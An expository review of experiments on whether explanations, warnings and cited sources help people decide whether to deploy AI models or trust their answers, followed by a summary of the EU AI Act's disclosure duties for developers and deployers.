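Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

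The researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier got eight right, but misclassified a wolf pictured without snow and a husky pictured in snow. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that contributed most to the prediction.

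The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. Only two students mentioned neither, so at least one of the three who trusted the classifier must have noticed the snow or the background.

No group of students looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look, since both mistakes suggested that the classifier relied on it, and being asked the same question twice may have made students suspicious. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so a student who distrusted every classifier would have got a perfect score.

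False alarms could cancel much of the benefit. Take the developer from the earlier example, for whom 10% of models are faulty, a sound model gains 10 and a faulty one loses 100. If explanations cut the share of faulty models that reviewers pass from 10/27 to 3/27, they save

0.1 × 7/27 × 100 ≈ 2.6

per model. Each extra percentage point of sound models that reviewers reject costs 0.09, so the saving would disappear if explanations made them reject another 29% of sound models.

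### Choosing the better of two classifiers

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Both classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism. One had learned from newsgroup posts and relied partly on words in their headers. The word "Posting", for example, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are about atheism. The researchers removed many of these words before training the other classifier.

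| Classifier | Accuracy on posts from the same collection | Accuracy on web pages from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Mechanical Turk workers who were not machine learning experts compared two classifiers by looking at explanations of both side by side, with up to six influential words for each of six documents. They were good at choosing the better classifier, even though it had the lower score on the ordinary test. They did best when an algorithm selected documents whose explanations together covered as many of the influential words as possible. Random selection worked less well, probably because it can show the same few words repeatedly.

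This experiment is the better evidence that explanations can improve a deployment decision, because the usual basis for the decision gives the wrong answer. But the workers had an easier job than someone judging a single model, since they only had to decide which list of words made more sense. A developer who already had the web pages could have measured accuracy on them, as the researchers did. Explanations would be more useful to a developer who does not yet have data from the setting where the model will be used.

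Workers also used the explanations to improve the classifier. They marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of a person's time in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

### Dog classifiers for sale

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

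One model was sound, another had learned from randomly assigned breed names, and a third had lost the trained weights in its last layer. As a third faulty case, the testers saw the sound model's answers for breeds it had never learned. In all three faulty cases, they rejected the model mainly because the breed names were wrong, which they could see without a heat map.

The remaining model had learned from pictures in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. Such a model can still name the breed correctly against the usual background, so the heat maps were the main evidence against it. The table gives the average ratings for the three kinds of heat map.

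| Heat map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 | −1.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | −1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | +0.2 |

The testers clearly preferred the sound model with two kinds of heat map, but rated the faulty one slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. For every kind, most testers said that the faulty model's heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended selling the model anyway.

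Every tester had heat maps, so the experiment can't show how much the maps helped. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people can tell when a model names the wrong dog breed. Testers of a model for reading X-rays might not be able to tell when its answers were wrong, and might rely more on explanations.

### Faults that testers do not expect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. One group saw only the classifier's predictions. The faulty model relied on an irrelevant feature of its training pictures. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible features of this kind.

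Some participants saw heat maps, some saw scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, such as floppy ears, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
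| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no method led people to reject it conclusively. Still, the medians slightly favour heat maps and concept scores. People with either rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people with only predictions rated the two the same. A company that ships only what its testers recommend might have stopped the faulty model, but one that ships unless they object would have released it. Seeing influential training pictures made people more cautious about both models but didn't help them tell the two apart.

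An example from the same paper helps explain why a fault is easier to find when the tester expects it. The researchers trained a model to judge a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The model learned to use the tag. To discover this from heat maps, a tester has to look at a tagged X-ray and ask for the explanation of the answer "before puberty". With concept scores, the tester has to collect pictures of tags and test for them, because the scores for the wrist or the finger joints look normal. With influential training pictures, the tester has to start from a tagged X-ray and notice that the influential pictures have tags too.

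A tester who suspects the tag can run any of these tests quickly. A tester who doesn't suspect it could test every concept they can think of, but if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 tests of a sound model will produce about five false alarms. Heat maps also gave false alarms, since they often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it.

Some faults are also hard to see. Heat maps and concept scores did poorly when the researchers blurred the backgrounds of one class instead of adding a tag, even when they tested for the blur itself. Written explanations might be better at revealing unexpected faults, as long as they are true, because they could identify the blur, while a heat map could at best show that the background mattered. There is a hint of this in MILAN, which labeled almost a third of an object classifier's neurons as text detectors.

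*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown faults, though it evaluates the explanations and not people's decisions. Developers can also automate part of the search for faults. *UNMASK* (2026) screens many possible shortcuts in a text classifier by looking at cases where each shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, if a classifier of film reviews has learned to treat a famous director's name as praise, it will call negative reviews positive more often when they mention the director. Nobody has to suspect the director's name beforehand, but it does have to be among the candidates screened.

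### Data scientists who approved models despite their doubts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied professionals using the kinds of chart they might use at work. They trained models to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 and built in six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the models associate that age with a high income. They then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the data and a model using charts that showed how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

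On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain away what they had noticed. After running tests on the odd ages, one concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" (SHAP is the method that had produced the charts.)

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, who rated from 1 to 7 how ready a model was for deployment. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their deployment ratings were no lower than the others'. About two thirds of all participants gave ratings above the midpoint.

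An explanation can change what people believe about a model without changing what they decide. Many participants based their ratings on intuition or on performance figures. Others were confident because there were charts, though fewer than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of them. In MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), Kaur said it was particularly surprising that people made up stories to justify oddities in the data. People with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings, and those who investigated the oddities tended to argue against deployment.

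### Written rules that left out race

The most direct approve-or-reject experiment, in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), used text in the form of if-then rules. The researchers surveyed law students about a model that would predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students said it should use previous jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

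In one experiment, 41 law students each saw either a model's real rules or one of three sets of rules written to explain the model. Each of the three sets gave the same answer as the model for at least 97% of defendants. The students answered yes or no to "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What the students read | Said yes |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
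| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

The misleading rules could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. If all the defendants of one race lived in one district, a rule about the district would always agree with a model that used race. Someone who read that rule would predict the model's answers perfectly but would be wrong about why it gave them. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of them still approved the model.

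The experiment matters to deployers because they often get explanations from the company selling the model. A deployer could reveal this model's flaw by changing only a defendant's race and comparing the predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students ask for explanations that separated defendants by race or gender, and only one trusted the model. However, only about ten students saw each set of rules, and all the students judged a bad model.

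### What a test of written explanations would need

The closest recent experiment, *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used text to explain visual explanations. The researchers asked 60 people who were not AI experts to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave identical answers on the five pictures shown, so only their visual explanations differed. Participants chose once before and once after either chatting with a language model about such explanations or reading about them alone for 15 minutes.

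Chatting with a model that the researchers had trained for this improved people's choices more than reading did. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) had found a similar benefit when human experts answered the questions. But Zhang and colleagues had picked pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, so the experiment tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether explanations in general reveal the better model.

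Other recent experiments have tested different tasks. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) and *VisionLogic* (2025), participants predicted a model's answers, and the first paper reused the task of telling wolves from huskies. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared how AI judges and 38 people rated explanations. In audits, AI agents have mostly had to name a planted fault, not decide whether to approve the model.

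A test of written explanations could borrow most of its design from the older experiments. Reviewers would judge both sound and faulty models without knowing which faults to expect. The faulty models would have to answer correctly on the examples shown, or reviewers would reject them for visible mistakes. Some reviewers would get no explanation and spend the same time trying their own inputs, as a deployer could. Others would get a fluent explanation of a different model, as Kaur's participants got mislabelled charts. If reviewers with the wrong explanations approved as many models as those with the right ones, the content of the explanations would not be affecting their decisions.

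The test would also need more people than most of these experiments had. If each reviewer judged one faulty model, it would need about 90 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct rejections from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. AI reviewers would be cheaper, but explanations helped AIs far more than they helped people in Hong and Roth's prediction experiment, so results from AI reviewers might not apply to a human review board.

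## Telling users in writing where a model can be relied on

After an organisation adopts a model, the people who use it still have to decide whether to accept each answer. They can be helped by a description of the model's behaviour given in advance, such as a warning that it often misjudges short reviews, or by an explanation attached to every answer, as chatbots usually provide. The description summarises how the model did on past cases with known answers, while the explanation is mostly an argument that the answer is correct, which the user has to judge.

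### Warnings about groups of cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 crowdworkers for three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten classes, and identifying ten species of bird. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a short warning on cases from groups where the AI did badly. The warning gave the AI's accuracy on that group or named the two classes the AI confused.

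The researchers simulated the AI so they could choose its mistakes. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in the other. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

In the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. The difference was not significant for satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. But people with the warnings were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw the AI's answers without them, so the evidence that the warnings themselves helped is fairly weak.

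The warnings seem to have worked in two ways. With the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone because they accepted its mistakes, and the warning prevented this. The more consistent effect was that people who had seen warnings on other cases tended to follow the AI more on the ordinary ones. Cabrera and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that an AI seems more reliable when its errors are confined to a few predictable groups.

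People in the review task could have gained much more from the warnings than they did. A review is either real or fake, so someone who knows that the AI is right only 20% of the time on a group of reviews can reverse its answers and be right 80% of the time. Following the AI on ordinary cases and reversing it in both weak groups would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%. The AI alone was right on 73%, and people did worse than that even with the warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

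A written warning about a model's weakness is useful until the developer can remove the weakness. Cabrera and colleagues note that repairing one fault in a model often causes others, and that the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find. The developer has to revise the warning whenever the model changes.

### Finding the groups and putting them into words

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes IntegrAI, a method that finds groups in data and writes their descriptions. For each example, it needs the right answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gave working alone, and a record of whether a person with access to the AI relied on it.

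IntegrAI first converts each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together. It then searches for regions in which people would do better if they changed their habits. The gain from a rule in region N is

G(N) = Σ (loss under people's present habits − loss under the rule),

where the sum covers all examples in the region and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose that people ignore the AI on 100 photographs of highways at night and get 70 right, while the AI gets 85 right. The rule "use the AI here" then has a gain of 15. If people already used the AI on those photographs, the gain would be 0 and the rule would not be worth teaching. IntegrAI also requires that a region be neither too small nor too large, and that the same advice suit most of its examples.

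To describe a region, a language model reads captions of 15 examples inside it and 5 outside it, then writes a sentence that separates them. A program finds the outside example that best fits the sentence and the inside example that fits it worst, adds both to the lists, and has the model write a new sentence. In one case, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the model revised its description and eventually specified an uncongested highway.

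Users learn the rules in a series of lessons. In each lesson, they judge an example and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the region, advice on whether to use the AI there, and the accuracy of people and of the AI in that region.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with about 50 people in each group.

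| Who judged the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People without the AI | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after lessons without descriptions | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons with descriptions | 82.6% |
| People with the AI, after lessons with descriptions, plus advice on each photograph | 79.9% |
| People with the AI and advice on each photograph, no lessons | 81.4% |

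Only the lessons with descriptions, used on their own, significantly improved accuracy over having the AI without lessons. The 5.4-point gain made people with the AI more accurate than either people or the AI alone. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the descriptions. The lessons without descriptions also used different regions, found by an earlier method called Domino, and the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be chance.

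The comparison also understates what written information might do, because everyone in the study had read a short card about the AI. The card gave the AI's accuracy for several kinds of photograph, such as 62% for those with one to four traffic lights and 86% for those with none. The 5.4 points are therefore the gain from adding lessons to the card, and the experiment did not measure the gain from the card itself.

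The lessons had no effect in a second task, in which people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. People answered 52.8% of the questions correctly on their own, 75.0% with the model, and 74.4% with the model and the lessons. GPT-3.5 alone scored 72.9%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model was so much better than the participants that there was little to teach them about when to ignore it. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. In some of these it wrote that the question could not be answered from the information given, which may already have warned people not to rely on the answer.

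### One-sentence rules from MaNtLE

Many deployers do not have records of how people answer with and without an AI. *MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) introduced a method for classifiers of tabular data that needs only about ten cases and the classifier's prediction for each. It writes a rule for those cases, such as that an income classifier seldom predicts $50,000 or less for people with more than a high school education.

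MaNtLE is a language model trained on about 200,000 artificial tables, each paired with a known rule. For a new table, the best version writes a candidate rule starting with each column, so that it considers every feature, and keeps the rule that agrees with the highest number of the classifier's predictions. Menon and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, but a rule can agree with a classifier without being the reason for its predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading bail rules did this.

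The rules also fitted new cases much less well. On data about income, reoffending and travel insurance, the best version's rules agreed with 69% to 75% of the predictions they came from, but with only 51% to 61% of predictions on new cases. Each classifier had two possible answers, so random guessing would match about half. Choosing among rules from eight sets of ten cases improved the results on the income data, so a deployer should give MaNtLE as many cases as possible and test its rule on cases it hasn't seen.

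In a user study, 23 crowdworkers predicted an income classifier's answers before and after reading an explanation. With MaNtLE, their predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19%. With LIME, they improved in 15% and got worse in 38%. With Anchors, which gives precise rules that each cover few cases, the figures were 19% and 31%. MaNtLE did best, but the other two methods made predictions worse more often than they improved them, so beating them is a weak test.

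In a pilot study, people had difficulty interpreting words like "seldom", so the researchers replaced them with confidence values. MaNtLE's rules also rarely combined two conditions, even when the true rule did, and some contained numerical mistakes. The rules describe what the classifier predicts, but not how often it is right. A loan officer could use one to notice that a classifier makes strange predictions for a whole group, but would need accuracy figures to decide whether to rely on the classifier for that group.

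### Beliefs about errors that turn out to be false

People can also write the descriptions themselves after looking at a model's mistakes. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions are correct. Fifteen computing students looked at groups of photographs in which an image model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli, and described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

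Of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% when Domino chose the photographs, 49% when a similar method called PlaneSpot chose them, and 35% when they were a random selection of mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than the random selection.

Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. For example, suppose a model detects the train in 70% of all photographs of trains and in 70% of the snowy ones. In 200 snowy photographs it would miss 60 trains, and a program that looks for similar mistakes could collect 20 of them. Anyone who saw those 20 would notice the snow and wrongly conclude that it was the problem.

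Three students described each group of photographs, and at least one disagreed with the others on 75% of the groups chosen by Domino or PlaneSpot. If a car company acted on a false belief about snow, it might delay a launch in cold regions unnecessarily. Johnson and colleagues conclude that developers should check a description on new data before acting on it. Developers should also do this before giving the description to users, who usually can't check it themselves.

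### Explanations attached to each answer

When a chatbot gives reasons for an answer, it usually presents facts about the subject, not about its own workings. The reasons could still help a user decide whether to accept the answer, even if they are little help in predicting how the model would answer other questions.

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, and leaving the decision to the AI would have raised it further.

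Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted important words in the reviews and gave written justifications for answers to the logic questions. On every task, people with the AI did better than either alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

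Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. A user who rejects an answer gives the opposite one. Without explanations, the user accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Explanations make every answer more convincing, so these rates rise to 80% and 55%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 42 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
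| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| User's correct decisions | 66 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

The user gains six correct decisions and loses six, so the score does not change. But if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose, the explanations make things worse.

More generally, let p be the share of answers that are right, a the rise in acceptance of right answers and b the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. Explanations increase the number of correct decisions only if

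p × a > (1 − p) × b.

With the same rates of acceptance and an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations would raise the user's score from 68 to 73, but a user who accepted everything would score 80. If an experiment reports only overall accuracy, readers cannot tell whether the explanations helped people spot mistakes or made them more compliant.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

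In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and GPT-3.5 judged 78% of them correctly. The table gives the crowdworkers' accuracy separately for claims where the model's explanation reached the right verdict and claims where it did not.

| What people read | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
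|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| The model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, and they took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. These averages favor explanations, but when the model was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy from 49% to 35%. People spent about as long on right explanations as on wrong ones, which suggests they were not examining doubtful ones more carefully.

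When people caught a wrong explanation, it was often because it contradicted itself. One explanation stated that a claim about where a judge died and was buried was false, then gave facts that supported the claim. Reading arguments for both sides also helped people when the model's verdict was wrong, but it made them less accurate when the verdict was right, because GPT-3.5 could argue well for the wrong side. It invented a ranking to support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre was third in career wins, when he was fifth.

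These results are about a model from 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they can still be persuasive when wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with 3,996 Americans that models arguing against a conspiracy theory were not consistently more persuasive than models arguing for it.

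### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations against source links in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI. The researchers had prepared its answers in 2024 using GPT-4o and made half of them wrong.

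| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a deployer would want. The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help.

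Whether explanations or sources are better depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions than explanations alone until the AI was right about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations would do better because people would see fewer wrong answers they might accept. Providing both does slightly better than explanations alone in each column, and would overtake sources alone once the AI was right about 57% of the time. A deployer with a fairly accurate model would therefore probably provide both, unless wrong answers are especially harmful.

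The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. People chose whether to open a source, so some of this difference may be because those who did were more careful in general.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people notice wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about South America, the model answered yes but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions.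 However, a model that gives more consistent explanations for its wrong answers would give users fewer chances to notice its errors.

In a smaller study before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, thought the reasons it gave showed how it had reached its answer. This could make users trust an answer more than the reasons justify.

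### Doctors and cited evidence

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions, summarises several randomised trials with doctors. In one trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Both trials tested access to a model, not the effect of its explanations. Jabbour and colleagues came closer to testing explanations. They gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, which made the clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

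Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined written answers with citations. Their system, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites passages to support its answer. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

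The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they responded to CORA depended strongly on what they thought of its citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
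| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors thus accepted both right and wrong answers more often when the citations seemed supportive. The second row contains only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The doctors themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, and one who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much the citations contributed to the improvement.

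The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors would therefore have scored higher on these questions by accepting every answer CORA gave. Bansal and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which the AI is better than the people it helps and greater reliance on it looks like better judgement.

When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. A hospital could use this to decide which answers need a second opinion. But it should not treat supportive citations as proof. In the 23 cases where a doctor was right and CORA was wrong but seemed to have support, the doctor deferred to CORA 15 times.

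Kim and colleagues found that sources make people less likely to accept wrong answers. This can be reconciled with Chanda and colleagues' findings if the effect of a source depends on whether the reader finds a conflict between it and the answer. Many of Kim's participants said they had rejected an answer because a source contradicted it. In CORA's most dangerous mistakes, the doctor read the source and saw no conflict.

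### Why some of the written information helped

The most helpful text gave users information they could not have worked out from the case and the AI's answer. For example, a warning that an AI confuses two kinds of woodpecker comes from earlier tests with known answers, and a source comes from outside the model. An explanation that only argues for the answer adds much less. This agrees with the proof by Guo and colleagues that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both.

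Users also need to be able to act on the information. People could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew that the AI could not, but they still found short hotel reviews hard to judge even with a warning. Knowing the model's weaknesses may not help users who are much less accurate than the model, as with the exam questions, and there is little to gain when users are already very accurate, as with the satellite images.

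Most of these studies used simulated AIs or models from 2024 and earlier. The weaknesses of more accurate models are harder to describe because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. A model that is wrong 1% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 test cases, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. Developers might have to seek out difficult cases and test any pattern they find on new cases.

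None of these experiments compared descriptions given in advance with explanations attached to each answer for the same model and task. A deployer could run this comparison before choosing between them by giving one group of users the descriptions, a second group the explanations, and a third only the answers. Measuring separately how often each group accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones would show whether either kind of text helps users spot mistakes or only makes them agree with the model more often.

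## What laws and hospitals require developers to tell deployers

An organisation can warn its staff about a model's weaknesses only if it knows about them, and it usually has to learn about them from the developer. The European Union's AI Act specifies what developers of certain systems must disclose. American hospitals rely on voluntary labels and a federal rule, mainly for tools that predict which patients are about to become seriously ill.

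### Instructions for use under the AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives the examples of software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit. The overview justifies the law partly on the ground that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The Act nevertheless requires very little explanation of a system's internal workings.

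Developers (the Act calls them providers) must supply instructions for use with each high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, lists the minimum contents. A lender choosing a credit-scoring system could use the main items like this:

| What the instructions must cover | What the lender could decide |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Not to use a system built for credit cards on mortgages |
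| Accuracy and robustness, as tested and as expected in use, and known circumstances that could affect them | Whether it beats the present system, and when to switch it off |
| Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | Which uses to forbid |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Whether to send some applicants to a loan officer instead |
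| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | Whether its own records are good enough |
| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, where applicable | Whether it can give rejected applicants a reason |
| Help in interpreting the output, where applicable | Which scores need a second look |
| Measures for human oversight | How many trained staff it needs |

Nearly all of these items describe behaviour that a developer can test. The item on explaining output comes closest to an account of internals, and it is required only "where applicable". A list of influential features and a chatbot's paragraph of reasons would both seem to satisfy it. The article does not require the developer to test whether either is faithful. It does require the instructions to be correct, so a developer who presented a merely plausible explanation as the model's real reasons would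 be taking a legal risk.

Article 13 also opens with a broader requirement that a system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A guide for engineers, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, recommends explainability techniques for meeting both this requirement and the narrower items. That is sensible advice, but Article 13 does not name any technique. If a credit score's error rates are well measured, a lender might be able to use it appropriately even if nobody can say how the network arrived at it.

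### What deployers must do with the information

The instructions matter more than a product manual usually does because deployers have to follow them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use the system as instructed, monitor it based on the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also keep any of its logs that they control for at least six months.

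This makes a precise statement much more useful than a vague one. Suppose the instructions give an expected accuracy of 90% for applicants under 25, but the lender's records show 70%. The lender then has a reason to investigate and perhaps suspend the system. If the instructions had described the system's performance for young applicants only as good, the lender would have had no figure to compare with its records.

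Deployers may not realise how much of this work is their responsibility. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act, describes a common misconception that providing this evidence is the vendor's job.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from deployers of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 excludes one listed use, critical infrastructure.

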